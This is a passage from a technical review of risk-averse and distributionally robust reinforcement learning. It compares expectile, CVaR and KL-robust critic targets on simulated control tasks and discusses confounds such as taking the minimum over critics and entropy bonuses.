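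In two of Luo and Delage's tasks, certain regions are risky because their rewards are random. On the lunar lander, every step in the right half of the screen adds reward noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 3. On the inverted pendulum, the noise appears to the right of centre. Averaged over ten seeds, the expectile and CVaR versions both spend more time in the quiet region than a risk-neutral baseline. On the lander, the expectile version also has better returns in its worst fifth of episodes, while the CVaR version scores slightly below the baseline. An earlier expectile method based on PPO fails to learn a reasonable policy on either task in the same number of steps. Luo and Delage don't change the dynamics after training, so these results cover randomness in the rewards but not errors in the model.

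Only mild risk aversion worked well. Luo and Delage chose a CVaR level of 0.9 on both tasks, the least cautious of the three they tried. At that level, the risky action in the running example would have a value of 8.89. The expectiles they chose correspond to k = 2.3 on the lander and k = 1.5 on the pendulum. They suggest that strong risk aversion hinders exploration while the critic is still inaccurate.

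The nested objective is another possible explanation, because its per-step risk penalties add up over an episode. Without discounting, 100 steps in the lander's noisy half lower nested CVaR at level 0.9 by about 56 points, while static CVaR of the total noise falls by only about 6.

### The price of a fixed radius

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a badly chosen radius can hurt performance. They train PPO with KL-robust targets on four simulated robots, using five seeds. In the tests, they randomly rescale each physical parameter by up to 10% or up to 50%. The table gives average returns.

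| Robot | PPO, 10% | Fixed radius, 10% | Growing radius, 10% | PPO, 50% | Fixed radius, 50% | Growing radius, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Humanoid | 133 | 132 | 216 | 127 | 128 | 215 |

On Walker2d, robust training with a high fixed radius earns 71% less return than PPO under mild changes and also does worse under strong ones. It gains a little on HalfCheetah and makes little difference on Humanoid.

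Their remedy is to start with a small radius and increase it as the policy improves. They show that as the radius grows, the robust value falls at a rate of γ/(1−γ) times the average of 1/β, so the dual network already measures how much a larger radius would lower the value. In the running example, 1/β is about 12 at a radius of 0.044, and raising the radius by 0.01 lowers the risky action's worst-case value by about 0.12.

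The radius stops growing when this penalty balances the term pulling it towards its target, so it usually ends up below the target. Some of the gain over the fixed baseline may therefore come from training with a smaller radius. However, Satheesh and colleagues do show results for several fixed radii on Hopper, where policies trained with small radii failed under perturbation and those trained with large radii were too cautious.

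Each stored transition contains one next state. If the algorithm computes the dual from that single state, the target is V(s') − δ/β, and a perfectly trained dual network would remove the penalty δ/β. The paper's result may therefore partly show the effect of an imperfect dual network. The "domain randomisation" baseline draws the radius at random and keeps the physics fixed, so it isn't a test of ordinary domain randomisation.

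### Pessimism that ordinary critics already have

Many actor-critic methods train two or more critics and use the lowest estimate, because an actor learns to choose actions that a single critic overrates. This also lowers the estimated values of uncertain actions. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest of two estimates averages 0.56σ below the true value, and the lowest of five averages 1.16σ below it. A robust target with a KL ball of radius 0.2 lowers a value by roughly 0.63 standard deviations of V(s'). Adding one to such a method therefore makes its already pessimistic estimates more pessimistic.

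In the DR-SAC experiments, the SAC baseline takes the same minimum, over two critics in three tasks and five in the other two, so the reported gains are in addition to any from the minimum. Cui and colleagues don't test the robust target without the minimum, so they can't show how much the target would achieve alone. The other two methods don't have this problem, because RAPO uses a single value critic, as PPO does, and Luo and Delage use a single Q-critic instead of taking a minimum over several.

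*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the effect of a risk-averse target from that of taking the minimum of two critics. It replaces the minimum with an expectile target and reports better results. The expectile method is also more robust to changed environments than standard algorithms, and a version with domain randomisation is competitive with the best robust methods. A risk-averse target can thus serve the same purpose as the minimum. A full test would compare ordinary and robust targets, each with one critic and with several, but none of these studies reports such a test.

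*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) finds that SAC's two critics can disagree sharply when an adversary disturbs training. Taking the minimum of their estimates then underestimates values and destabilises the policy, so the paper adds a penalty for disagreement between the critics.

SAC's bonus for random actions is a second confound. According to *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such bonuses give some protection against changed transitions but can't provide full robustness. For any positive bonus weight and any CVaR level, the paper also constructs a problem in which the bonus lowers the CVaR of the return by an arbitrarily large amount, because it doesn't favour low-variance paths. DR-SAC and SAC both use the bonus, but comparing DR-SAC with a method that lacks it mixes the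 bonus's effect with that of the robust target.
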